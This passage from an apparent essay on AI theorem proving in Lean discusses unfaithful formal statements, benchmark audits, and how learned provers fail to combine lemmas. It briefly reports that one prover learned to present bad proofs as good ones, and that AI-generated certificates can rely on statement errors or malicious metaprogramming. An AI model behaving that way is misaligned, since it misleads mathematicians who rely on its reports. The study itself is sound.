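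Trying an example exposes the mistake. The number 6 should satisfy both hypotheses, but here its divisors include 6 itself and add up to 12. This test takes little effort and catches vacuous theorems, though a theorem can pass it and still be unfaithful in some other way.

### The reading list

To find out what `perfect_even` establishes, a person has to read:

- the final statement with all its hypotheses, including any declared further up the file
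- every definition the statement uses, and the definitions behind those, down to a library the reader trusts
- the notation, and the implicit arguments that Lean fills in without showing them
- the axiom report

`Helper` isn't on the list. Like the internal definitions of the Fermat proof, it doesn't appear in the final statement, so it can't change what the theorem claims.

Implicit arguments are easy to overlook. The expression 1 / 2 * 2 equals 1 for rational numbers but 0 for natural numbers, where division rounds down. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of formal research problems, notes that the question "1 / 2 * 2 = ?" can have either answer, because Lean determines the type of number only after processing both sides.

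*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case in a formal statement by Claude Opus 5.5 about the number of commutative groups with n elements. Lean had filled in the same built-in operation for every group, so the statement counted them all as the same group and gave their number as 1, although there are two when n = 4.

### A quantifier and a minus sign

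The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours that lets every pair of joined vertices have different colours. Erdős Problem 944 asks whether, for all k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, some graph has chromatic number k and a further property that depends on r. (Thomas Bloom's website numbers more than a thousand problems that Paul Erdős posed.) An early formal version in DeepMind's collection put the set of vertices, V, in the wrong place. In simplified form:

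```
written:   ∀ (V : Type), ∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
intended:  ∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (V : Type) (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
```

The written version requires a suitable graph on every set of vertices, even a set of just one. A graph with one vertex doesn't need four colours, so a few lines of Lean refute the statement. The refutation is valid, but it doesn't settle Erdős's question.

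Library conventions can change a statement just as much. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so a subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. With this convention, Fermat's Last Theorem seems to have a counterexample:

```
theorem fermat_fails : ∃ x y z n : ℕ,
    0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧ 2 < n ∧ x^n + y^n - z^n = 0 :=
  ⟨1, 1, 2, 3, by norm_num⟩
```

Here 1³ + 1³ − 2³ is 2 − 8, which Lean evaluates to 0. The statement would be false, and therefore unprovable, if it were written as x^n + y^n = z^n. The minus sign in the earlier theorem about odd squares is harmless because the square of an odd natural number is at least 1.

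Mathlib also defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI-written statement that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The statement is false because the set containing only the zero matrix is closed under both but does not contain the identity.

### What audits have found

Researchers had used miniF2F, the competition benchmark in the DeepSeek case, for years before Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared its formal and informal statements by hand in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025). They corrected over 300 Lean statements for the 488 problems. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as formalized, and 81 were drastically easier than the originals. After they restored the difficulty of the 45 easier problems in the test half, the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model solved 27 of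 them instead of 37.

Human reviewers check every contribution to DeepMind's collection of 7,559 statements, but contributors have still fixed 291 unfaithful statements. In 48% of these cases, the formalizer misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a hypothesis. In 35%, the formalizer overlooked how Lean represents something, such as subtraction. Only 16 of the errors were already in the source.

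*Formal Conjectures* also reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen statements, excluding open problems. The audit combined earlier fixes with checks by people and language models, and it found 14 unfaithful statements, though the true number may be higher. Three were weaker than intended, four were impossible to prove, and seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier.

### Why provers find the broken statements

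An error rate of a few percent among statements can lead to a much higher one among solved problems. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 open problems are trivial by mistake, and that an AI system solves all of these and 1% of the other 950. It then has about 60 correct proofs, and 50 of them, or over 80%, are for the wrong problem.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and mathematicians judged them. Of 63 technically correct solutions, only 13 addressed the problem Erdős had intended. Most of the others relied on a different meaning of some technical term. For Problem 75, the website listing the problems had copied Erdős's wording accurately, but the wording itself was flawed.

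*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) shows a similar pattern in Lean. Its two small provers solved about 45% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and an automatic check flagged 6–10% of the solved statements as unfaithful. On three harder sets from the American competition AIME, the provers solved 5–19%, and the check flagged 25–88% of the solved statements. These percentages are rough because the AIME sets are small.

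Several AI solutions of Erdős problems in Lean raised the same doubt about whether the formal statement was right. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, to prove a formal version of Problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal, and Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem had to confirm the statement first. The statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The proof settled the easier of two versions of the problem. John Baez reports that for Problem 480, Aristotle found a trivial proof that depended on an error in the formal statement.

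Problem 728 was faulty before anyone formalized it. It asks for numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a + b greater than n + C log n and with a and b each larger than a small fixed fraction of n. As stated, a = b = n works for any large n, because both products then equal n!·n!. The problem needed an upper limit on a + b to exclude such answers. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the intended meaning was still unclear when Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle on 4 January. Two days later, Aristotle produced a formal proof of a stricter version, based on an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro.

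### When AI writes the statement

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks and had AI systems translate them into Lean. Their own agent, based on GPT-5.2, could revise a statement until Lean accepted it. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations, but only 57.7% passed both Lean and a faithfulness test, which required a score of at least 9 out of 10 from each of two language models. Without seeing the models' scores, three people then reviewed the 67 translations that Lean had accepted but that failed the test. At least two of the three confirmed errors in 54 translations, about 24% of the 227 statements.

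Feedback from Lean caused many of these errors. Averaged over several versions of the agent, it raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from statements that failed the faithfulness test. When an agent edits a statement until it compiles, it may change what the statement means.

Newer models do better. GPT-5.2 judged single-attempt translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and accepted 83% of the statements from each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected, and found real errors in only four, though Opus was judging some of its own translations. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the textbooks are public, so the newer models' true error rate is unknown.

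As translations improve, an imperfect judge becomes less useful. Suppose a judge makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If 300 of 1,000 translations are wrong, it rejects 270 wrong ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are justified. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 wrong ones and 99 good ones, so 8% are justified.

Language models can also be far too lenient. Ospanov and colleagues checked a translation system whose developers had reported 97% accuracy on miniF2F, as judged by a language model. Lean experts put its accuracy at 66%. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a language model judged 1,487 statements and agreed with the reference labels on 84.5%. On 143 graduate-level statements, however, it flagged 78 as unfaithful, and only 40 of those were.

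The kernel can help with some of these cases by checking a proof that a statement is false or that its hypotheses contradict each other. In *ProofPatch*, this method flagged only eight of the graduate-level statements, but seven of the flags were correct.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76–91% of a random sample of translations. In the review of rejected translations, the majority missed two errors that Lean later confirmed.

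### Tao's two warnings

In February 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that a Lean formalization, used correctly, can give extremely high confidence in a proof. But an AI-generated "Lean certificate" can be worthless if no Lean expert has supervised it. He listed two ways this can happen:

- The proof adds axioms beyond the standard three, or relies on malicious metaprogramming, meaning code that interferes with Lean itself.
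- The formal statement contains a subtle error that makes it provable on a technicality. This is a particular risk if an AI system wrote the statement too.

Software can handle most of the first problem. In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, Patel (2025) ran SafeVerify on 234 solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 that had compiled, and SafeVerify rejected 31. Most of the failures across the models tested came from native evaluation.

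For *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), Axiom Math's prover received a plain-language description of the conjecture and an instruction to "state and prove" it in Lean. It wrote both the statement and the proof without help, so a person still has to check that the statement matches the conjecture.

A formal statement is safer to trust if people wrote and examined it before anyone had a proof. In 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. DeepMind's collection already contained a formal statement of the conjecture, and a Lean proof using that statement confirmed the counterexample.

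In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) wants trusted statement files for many open problems, which comparator could match against submissions. Timothy Chow replied in the same discussion that ordinary theorems in preprints are harder. Few people scrutinize their formal versions, and an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the text.

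### Two statements that agree

Someone who doubts a formal statement P might have an AI system write a second version, Q, and use Lean to prove that P and Q are equivalent. If a person has already judged that Q states the intended claim, the proof extends that confidence to P. Otherwise, P and Q may contain the same mistake. For example, two versions of Fermat's Last Theorem could be equivalent but both wrong because they use truncated subtraction.

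Equivalence alone is also too weak a test, because any two proved theorems are equivalent. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem imply each other because both are true. The BEq test used by Zhang and colleagues therefore checks that the proof in each direction uses the other statement. They used 40 translations that an expert had confirmed as trusted references. BEq established equivalence for 113 of 183 pairs, and the search found no proof for the other 70.

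### Misleading displays

A reader relies on the statement the system displays, which may differ from the one the kernel checked. Freek Wiedijk calls a system Pollack-inconsistent if someone could derive a contradiction by typing its displayed theorems back in. He named the problem after Pollack, who had complained about it years earlier.

HOL systems, for instance, usually don't display the types of variables. For a type with only one element, this is a genuine theorem:

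```
∀x y. x = y
```

If someone types the same text back in, the system lets x and y have any type. The statement then covers the natural numbers too and implies 0 = 1. Wiedijk found that several widely used proof assistants had such problems. He proposed that a system should parse its own output before showing it, and add more detail if the result differs from the original.

Mark Adams built a proof assistant, HOL Zero, with a display designed to prevent such misreadings. He also argued that large formal proofs need independent audits. His main example was Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's project to formalize a proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. An auditor would export the finished proof from the original system, replay it in HOL Zero, and read the axioms, the relevant definitions and the final theorem there, without relying on the project's source files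 or the original display.

Chow (2025) asked in *Flyspecking Flyspeck* whether Lean users could do the same, and learned that they can export proofs to external checkers. He also worried that a later version of mathlib might change a definition, so that a theorem would still pass but mean something else. Floris van Doorn replied that each project fixes its version of mathlib, but that such changes could cause problems in unusual cases. Anyone who moves a project to a newer version therefore has to recheck the definitions behind its main theorem.

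### Can anyone know a theorem whose proof nobody has read?

Some people would deny that an unread proof gives mathematical knowledge, even if its statement is faithful. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised an objection of this kind in 1979, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem with a computer. He held that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it, but that nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. He concluded that mathematicians had accepted the theorem partly on experimental evidence, as physicists accept a measurement.

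He compared this to an imaginary community whose greatest mathematician, Simon, stops giving proofs and asks others to take his word. He asked why "the computer says" should count as a proof if "Simon says" doesn't.

Tyler Burge answered this kind of objection in the 1990s by arguing that people may accept what a rational source presents as true unless they have reason to doubt it. Hearing or reading a claim gives a person access to it, but the justification for believing it doesn't have to come from observation. In Burge's view, a person can therefore know a theorem through another mathematician, or through a computer, without the theorem becoming an experimental result.

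Burge's condition about reasons for doubt matters for AI systems because DeepSeek's smaller prover learned to present bad proofs as good ones, which is a reason not to trust a learned prover's claim that its proof is correct. A checker is more like a measuring instrument than a witness. Once people have examined and compared checkers, as Pollack recommended, they may rely on the results without repeating each check. This reliance is partly empirical, so Tymoczko may be right about the kind of knowledge it gives. But mathematicians also rely on colleagues and on memory, and few who use the classification of finite simple groups have read its whole proof.

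The objection is stronger when it concerns understanding. William Thurston argued in 1994 that the controversy over the four-colour proof reflected people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. A kernel's check doesn't explain why a theorem is true or give a mathematician an idea to use on the next problem.

People can try to recover that understanding afterwards. People wrote the Fel paper without AI after the prover had finished, because they see a research paper as a way to communicate ideas to other people. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* likewise turns Aristotle's Lean proof into an argument that a mathematician can follow. Neither paper was needed to establish that the formal theorem holds.

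## Where do learned provers fail to compose?

Once a reader has checked a theorem's statement, the kernel can check the proof, because valid steps always combine into a valid proof. Skill doesn't combine in the same way, so a learned prover that can prove A and B separately may still fail to prove something that follows from them in one step.

### Two copies of one inequality

These two Lean theorems show the difference:

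```
theorem seed (x : ℝ) : 4 * x^2 ≤ (x^2 + 1)^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x^2 - 1)]

theorem doubled (x y : ℝ) :
    (4 * x^2) * (4 * y^2) ≤ (x^2 + 1)^2 * (y^2 + 1)^2 :=
  mul_le_mul (seed x) (seed y) (by positivity) (by positivity)
```

To prove `seed`, somebody has to notice that (x² + 1)² − 4x² equals (x² − 1)², which is never negative. The tactic `nlinarith`, an extension of `linarith` that can multiply inequalities, then completes the proof. The proof of `doubled` cites `seed` for x and for y and multiplies the two inequalities using the library lemma `mul_le_mul`. The kernel checks that the types fit. It would accept the same line for any two inequalities that meet the lemma's conditions, whoever proved them.

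A learned prover given only the statement of `doubled` has to recognise the two halves, prove both and find the lemma that joins them. A prover that solves `seed` in most attempts might never prove `doubled`, because neither logic nor training guarantees that it will.

When the prover fails, it produces either no proof or one that the kernel rejects. If the kernel is sound, these failures therefore leave some theorems unproved but don't cause the kernel to accept a false statement.

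### From whole proofs to lemmas

Many provers write a complete proof in one pass and submit it to Lean. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) puts DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover in this group. One wrong line makes the whole proof fail, so developers usually allow many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Goedel-Prover-V2 also uses Lean's error messages to revise a failed proof.

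Other provers propose one tactic at a time. Lean runs the tactic and returns the remaining goals, and the prover proposes the next tactic. Because the prover can propose several tactics at each point, the possible proofs form a tree, and a search program chooses which branch to extend. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, searches this way. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), such provers call Lean too often to be efficient, while whole-proof provers call it too rarely.

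ByteDance's Seed-Prover states intermediate facts as lemmas, separate from the main proof. *Seed-Prover* (2025) illustrates this with a proof of 1 + 2 = 3 from two lemmas, 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. A whole-proof prover writes both facts inside the main proof, where they are lost if the attempt fails. Seed-Prover can keep the lemmas it has proved and combine lemmas from different attempts.

Proving the parts of a theorem separately can help a lot. Suppose a theorem has two independent halves, and a prover gets each half right in 5% of attempts. If it writes both halves in one pass, it succeeds in 0.25% of attempts, so 128 attempts give it a 27% chance of proving the theorem. If it spends 64 attempts on each half and keeps what works, its chance is 93%.

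Hilbert, a 2025 system, divides a theorem into subgoals, then divides any subgoal that is still too hard. Harmonic's Aristotle can start from a human-written plan. For *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026), Aristotle received Lean files with lemmas stated but not proved, and it filled in the proofs without changing the rest of the code.

Many newer systems rely on agents that call Lean and search mathlib while they work. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, runs on Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a model first writes a "blueprint", a graph of definitions and lemmas that leads to the target theorem. Agents then try to prove the lemmas in parallel, and a model revises the graph around the lemmas they couldn't prove.

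### A sum of fractions

One problem in miniF2F, the competition benchmark, comes from a 2002 American school contest. If n is a positive whole number and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is also a whole number, then n = 42. *Hilbert* (2025) reports that the largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model had failed to prove this in 8,196 attempts. Hilbert proved it with a single layer of lemmas. In ordinary notation, the argument rests on two of them:

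```
fraction:  if n > 0, then 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n = (41n + 42) / (42n)
k_is_one:  if n > 0 and 41n + 42 = k · 42n, then k = 1
```

To combine the lemmas, let k be the whole number that the sum equals. Then `fraction` gives 41n + 42 = k · 42n, and `k_is_one` gives k = 1. So 41n + 42 = 42n, and n = 42. `k_is_one` holds because k = 0 would make k · 42n equal 0, and k ≥ 2 would make it at least 84n, which is larger than 41n + 42.

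A decomposition like this can go wrong in several ways. One of its lemmas may be false. If `fraction` didn't require n > 0, it would be false at n = 0, where the left side would be 41/42 and the right side 0, because Lean defines division by zero as 0.

False lemmas are common. Chung and colleagues ran Goedel-Architect on the 672 problems now in PutnamBench, and on 292 of them it proved that at least one of the lemmas it had proposed was false. One such lemma claimed that every non-decreasing function f from whole numbers to whole numbers with f(ab) = f(a)f(b) is a power function. The prover refuted it with the function that is always 0, and the next version of the blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1. Another lemma claimed that doubling a number adds a zero at the end of its list of binary digits. That matches how people write binary numbers, but mathlib lists the digits in the opposite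 order, so the zero belongs at the front.

A lemma may also be true but useless. Hilbert's published proof includes a lemma that assumes every k satisfying the equation equals 1 and concludes that a particular k satisfying it equals 1, which only repeats the assumption. This did no harm here, but a plan of such lemmas would make no progress. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) instructs its planning model not to write redundant lemmas or lemmas that restate the problem's assumptions.

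Some lemmas are as hard to prove as the goal. In the fractions problem, proving the lemma "if the sum is a whole number, then it equals 1" would take almost as much work as proving the goal itself. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests provers on research-level computer science, tells its planning model not to assume a bound "that is itself the hard part".

Goedel-Architect had this trouble with a lemma about polynomials of degree five. It says that if the leading coefficient is 1 and the roots are five different whole numbers, positive or negative, the polynomial has more than two nonzero coefficients. The prover ran out of budget, but its report on the failure contained the right argument. A polynomial with one or two nonzero coefficients must be X⁵ or X⁵ + aXᵏ, and each form fails for its own reason:

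- X⁵ has only the root 0.
- X⁵ + aXᵏ has 0 as a repeated root if k is 2 or more.
- X⁵ + a has at most one whole-number root.
- X⁵ + aX has at most three.

The next blueprint made each case a separate lemma, and the system proved them all on that pass.

Finally, the lemmas may all be true and easy to prove but not enough to establish the theorem. Suppose the plan for the fractions problem replaced `k_is_one` with the weaker lemma "k is not 0". The lemmas would then not rule out k = 2. The theorem would still follow logically, because a true theorem follows from any assumptions, but a proof of the last step would have to include the missing argument. Prove2Me, the platform used for the Fermat proof, catches such gaps early because it accepts a sketch only after Lean has accepted the last step. Goedel-Architect first checks only that the graph is well formed, so it finds a gap when it tries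 to prove the main theorem.

### Testing skill at combining

In *Ineq-Comp*, Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared how well provers prove parts and how well they prove their combination. They started with 75 fairly easy olympiad-style inequalities, called seeds, and wrote a Lean proof of each. A third of the seeds use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM), a third use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the rest use other methods. They made two variants of each seed. One combines two copies of the seed with different variables, like `doubled` above. The other changes the variables slightly, such as by squaring each of them.

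These are the percentages solved in the AM-GM group:

| Prover | Attempts | Seeds | Two copies | Changed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 3,200 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| STP | 3,200 | 64 | 44 | 40 |
| Kimina-Prover 7B | 3,200 | 80 | 44 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 3,200 | 96 | 84 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with tree search | 12,800 | 60 | 8 | 28 |

Each percentage is based on 25 problems, so one problem changes it by four points. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did best, perhaps because its developers trained it to divide problems into subproblems. Its accuracy still fell more on Cauchy–Schwarz, from 76% on the seeds to 52% on the doubled versions.

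Zhao and colleagues also made 100 problems by combining two seeds in various ways. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 22 of them in 128 attempts, and each of the other whole-proof provers solved fewer than eight. All the provers did better on 50 inequalities from real contests and exams, although people would find those harder.

OpenAI's o3, working in ordinary language, had little trouble dividing such problems into parts, and most of its failures were mistakes within a single part. This suggests that the hard step is turning a simple plan into a formal proof, though no kernel checked o3's answers.

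These provers date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. Their scores show that a prover can be much worse at combining parts than at handling them separately, but they are weak evidence of how large the gap is now.

### The same theorem in other words

If a prover's success depended only on a statement's logical content, it would solve equivalent statements equally often. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues tested this on miniF2F in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (May 2026). They made 5 to 15 rewrites of each of the benchmark's 488 problems, about 5,700 statements in all. One rewrite, for example, replaces x² + 4x + 4 < 20 with (x + 2)² < 20. Lean proofs show that each rewrite is equivalent to the original, so a few extra lines turn a proof of either one into a proof of the other.

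DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, given eight attempts per problem and without first reasoning in words, solved 78.4% of the original problems in the validation half and 71.1% of randomly chosen rewrites. Its score fell by only two points in the test half. Developers use validation problems to choose between versions of a model, so the larger drop in the validation half suggests that the prover had adapted to the original wording.

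Provers that first reason in words lost less accuracy on the rewrites. With one attempt per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 58.9% of the originals and 56.0% of the rewrites. With 32 attempts, it solved 77.5% of the originals and 76.7% of the rewrites.

The wording of an individual problem could strongly affect whether a prover solved it. DeepSeek's prover failed all 64 attempts at some original problems but solved a rewritten version in all 16 attempts. Olejniczak and colleagues therefore divided the 64 attempts among eight versions of each problem, which raised the same prover's score on the transformed problems in Ineq-Comp from 37.3% to 45.5% without any new training.

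Unfamiliar definitions cause larger drops. In *TaoBench*, Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many standard concepts from scratch instead of taking them from mathlib. They also wrote a mathlib version of each exercise. Reviewers who knew both the subject and Lean checked that the versions were equivalent and corrected 33 of the translations.

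| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3% | 69.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3% | 70.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | 64.7% |

The four specialised provers lost about 28 points on average. The last three models, which are general-purpose, lost between 13 and 23. The larger Goedel model did 12 points better than the smaller one on Tao's definitions but only two points better on mathlib's, so size helped more with the unfamiliar definitions.

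### Would more attempts be enough?

A doubled inequality should take more attempts than its seed, because a single attempt must prove both copies. Goedel-Prover-SFT solved almost half of the AM-GM seeds within 32 attempts. If a seed takes about 32 attempts and the two copies are independent, the doubled version should take about 32 × 32, or 1,024, and the chance of solving it within 3,200 attempts would be about 96%. By this estimate, the prover should have solved nearly half of the 25 doubled problems, but it solved one.

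A shortage of attempts explains only part of the drop. Zhao and colleagues read the failed proofs and found that most provers relied on `nlinarith` with a list of squares. They rarely used AM-GM or Cauchy–Schwarz, even when the right inequality appeared in their comments. The trick that proves a small seed often fails on the doubled version, which has more variables and higher powers. Tree search didn't fix this either.

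### Training on the missing step

In the one direct test, training on combined problems helped a prover combine inequalities it had trained on but helped very little with others. Zhao and colleagues used 25 seeds to generate about 15,000 combined and transformed problems, obtained roughly 8,000 valid proofs from another model, and trained Goedel-Prover-SFT on them. Its score on doubled AM-GM problems rose from 4% to 56%, but it improved very little on problems built from the other 50 seeds.

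The results on Tao's definitions also suggest that training is a cause, because developers train these provers mainly on proofs that use mathlib. But the prompt for each exercise in Tao's style included its definitions, which the mathlib version didn't need, so some of the drop could come from the longer prompt.

Other evidence suggests that length alone is not the main problem. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 49.3% of Tao's exercises with the definitions in the prompt and 30.0% without them. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a prover for seL4, an operating-system kernel whose correctness people had already proved in Isabelle. Adding relevant context raised the prover's score from 24 to 57 of 105 theorems. In both tests, the benefit of the extra text outweighed any harm from the longer prompt. Length can still cause failures in projects that run for days. Anthropic's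 early Fermat attempts failed partly because the agents lost track of the work.

### Giving the prover the right lemmas

If provers fail mainly because they choose poor lemmas, then giving them good lemmas should let them succeed. Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TheoremBench* on well-known theorems that already had Lean proofs. In one version, the prover received only the theorem. In the other, it also received the earlier results used in the existing proof as hypotheses, so it could use them without proving them.

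| Prover, 64 attempts | Theorem alone | With the lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a comparison of 57 theorems, in which DeepSeek's prover proved three without the lemmas and 15 when given them. Finding the lemmas was therefore a large part of its difficulty, but it still failed on nearly three-quarters of the theorems when it only had to derive each one from the right lemmas. The other provers improved much less, and Goedel-Prover-SFT did not improve at all.

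Zhao and colleagues ran a related test on general-purpose models, putting the full Lean proof of the seed in the prompt and asking for a proof of the variant. They conclude that performance remained poor, but their scores show large gains. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with reasoning and 128 attempts, went from 33% to 84% on doubled Cauchy–Schwarz problems. It improved in five of the six groups of problems and got slightly worse only on doubled AM-GM problems, falling from 19% to 16%. They didn't repeat this test with the specialised provers.

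A plan in ordinary language can matter more than a list of lemmas. Chung and colleagues picked nine competition problems that Goedel-Architect had failed to solve from the formal statement alone, with 4 to 12 runs for each. When they started the blueprint from an informal proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept the other settings the same, the system solved all nine. This may overstate the usual benefit, because they chose problems on which the system had already failed, and the informal proofs came from a stronger model that contributed its own mathematical ideas. *MechMath* (2026) also reports a competition problem that its prover could solve only with an informal proof, but that experiment covered four problems.

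These experiments don't identify a single cause. More attempts and familiar wording both help. For the stronger provers, a good plan often helps most, and deriving the goal from good lemmas remains a separate difficulty.

### How much can the surrounding software do?

One reply is that a prover doesn't need to combine results in one pass. A scaffold, the software around a model, can divide the problem, run Lean, return error messages and try again. The kernel rejects bad attempts, so a system can make as many attempts as its owner will pay for, though each retry is another chance for a bad attempt to pass a weak check.

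Chung and colleagues tested this by running one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the same 200 PutnamBench problems in three setups. With 32 attempts, it solved 13 problems when it wrote each proof in one pass and 109 when it could call Lean and search mathlib. With Goedel-Architect's blueprint and eight rounds of revision, it solved 152. Since the model was the same, the gain came from how the software used it.

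Of all 672 problems, Goedel-Architect solved 200 with its first blueprints and 508 after 16 rounds of revision. It solved 597, or 88.8%, when it started from informal proofs and had up to four runs per problem. It also solved 242 of the 244 problems in miniF2F's test half with one blueprint each, and the other two with informal proofs and extra runs.

In larger projects, much of the benefit comes from reusing lemmas. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes agents that proved all 56 target theorems about a piece of software. The agents kept every result in a shared graph, so they could do each difficult induction once and cite it afterwards. A few basic lemmas supported more than half of the targets, and seven targets were used as lemmas for others.

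Different scaffolds can also give very different results on the same research paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) compares its system with Aristotle on two papers about Erdős problems. Aristotle ran for more than 40 hours on one paper and left two gaps, both at the deepest steps. After 24 hours on the other, it returned a single theorem without a proof. LeanMarathon proved every target in both. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, but they report that an earlier version of their scaffold stalled with 26 gaps.

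The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis show that AI systems can now combine lemmas on an enormous scale, but not whether newer systems still have the weaknesses found in the controlled tests. Those tests used no model newer than GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, and none of them ran a full lemma-building system on both versions of its problems. Goedel-Architect solved only three of the six problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its models' training data ended, and it needed informal proofs to solve those three.

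Retries and scaffolds also cost money. Chung and colleagues spent $294 on the run that solved 508 problems and $986 on the later runs that brought the total to 597. They estimate that running Hilbert once on the same problems, with a more expensive model, would cost at least $163,000. Unsolved problems cost the most because the system keeps trying until its budget runs out. In the $294 run, the 164 unsolved problems cost an average of $1.14 each, compared with $0.21 for each solved one, and accounted for almost two-thirds of the spending.

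## Can checking only part of a proof be enough?

A kernel checks every step of a formal proof, which takes a lot of computing time for the largest proofs. Replaying the full proof of Tomar's matrix theorem, for instance, would take about 530,000 processor-hours. Many AI-written arguments are also only partly formal, and a kernel can't check the informal parts. In both situations, people are tempted to check part of the proof and trust the whole.

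### Why spot checks fail

This old school "proof" that 2 = 1 starts from two equal numbers a and b that aren't zero:

```
1.  a = b
2.  a² = ab                      multiply by a
3.  a² − b² = ab − b²            subtract b²
4.  (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)    factorise
5.  a + b = b                    divide by a − b
6.  2b = b                       because a = b
7.  2 = 1                        divide by b
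```

Only line 5 is wrong, because a − b is 0. A reader who checked only the other six lines would find no error.

The odds get worse as a proof gets longer. The Fermat proof has 29,511 theorems on separate cards. Suppose that one of them were false and a reader checked 1,000 at random. The probability of missing the false one is

1 − 1,000 / 29,511 ≈ 0.966,

or about 97%. For a 95% chance of finding it, the reader would have to check 28,036 of them, which is nearly the whole proof.

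Sampling can show roughly how common errors are, as in DeepMind's audit of 100 formal statements. A benchmark is still useful with a few bad problems, but checking only part of a proof can miss a single false step that may invalidate the whole proof.

### Making one error show up everywhere

In the early 1990s, computer scientists found a way to rewrite a proof so that a few random checks are enough. The rewriting spreads any error over a large part of the text.

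Suppose someone claims to have coloured each of 29,511 points on a ring black or white so that neighbours always differ. The claim must be false, because the colours would have to alternate all the way round and 29,511 is odd. But a cheat can get every neighbouring pair right except one, so someone who checks one pair at random finds the bad one with probability 1/29,511.

The reader can instead ask for a table that shows whether each set of points contains an even (0) or odd (1) number of black points. The reader then flips a coin for each neighbouring pair and selects the pairs that come up heads. In a correct colouring, each pair contains exactly one black point, so counting the black points pair by pair gives the number of selected pairs. A point in two selected pairs is counted twice, which doesn't affect whether the total is even or odd, so the reader can check the total's parity with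 one table entry, the one for the points in exactly one selected pair.

A ring of three points shows the effect. Let a and c be black and b white, so that only the pair ca is wrong:

```
pairs selected    entry to read    should be    is
none              (no points)      0            0
ab                a, b             1            1
bc                b, c             1            1
ca                c, a             1            0    error
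ab, bc            a, c             0            0
ab, ca            b, c             0            1    error
bc, ca            a, b             0            1    error
ab, bc, ca        (no points)      1            0    error
```

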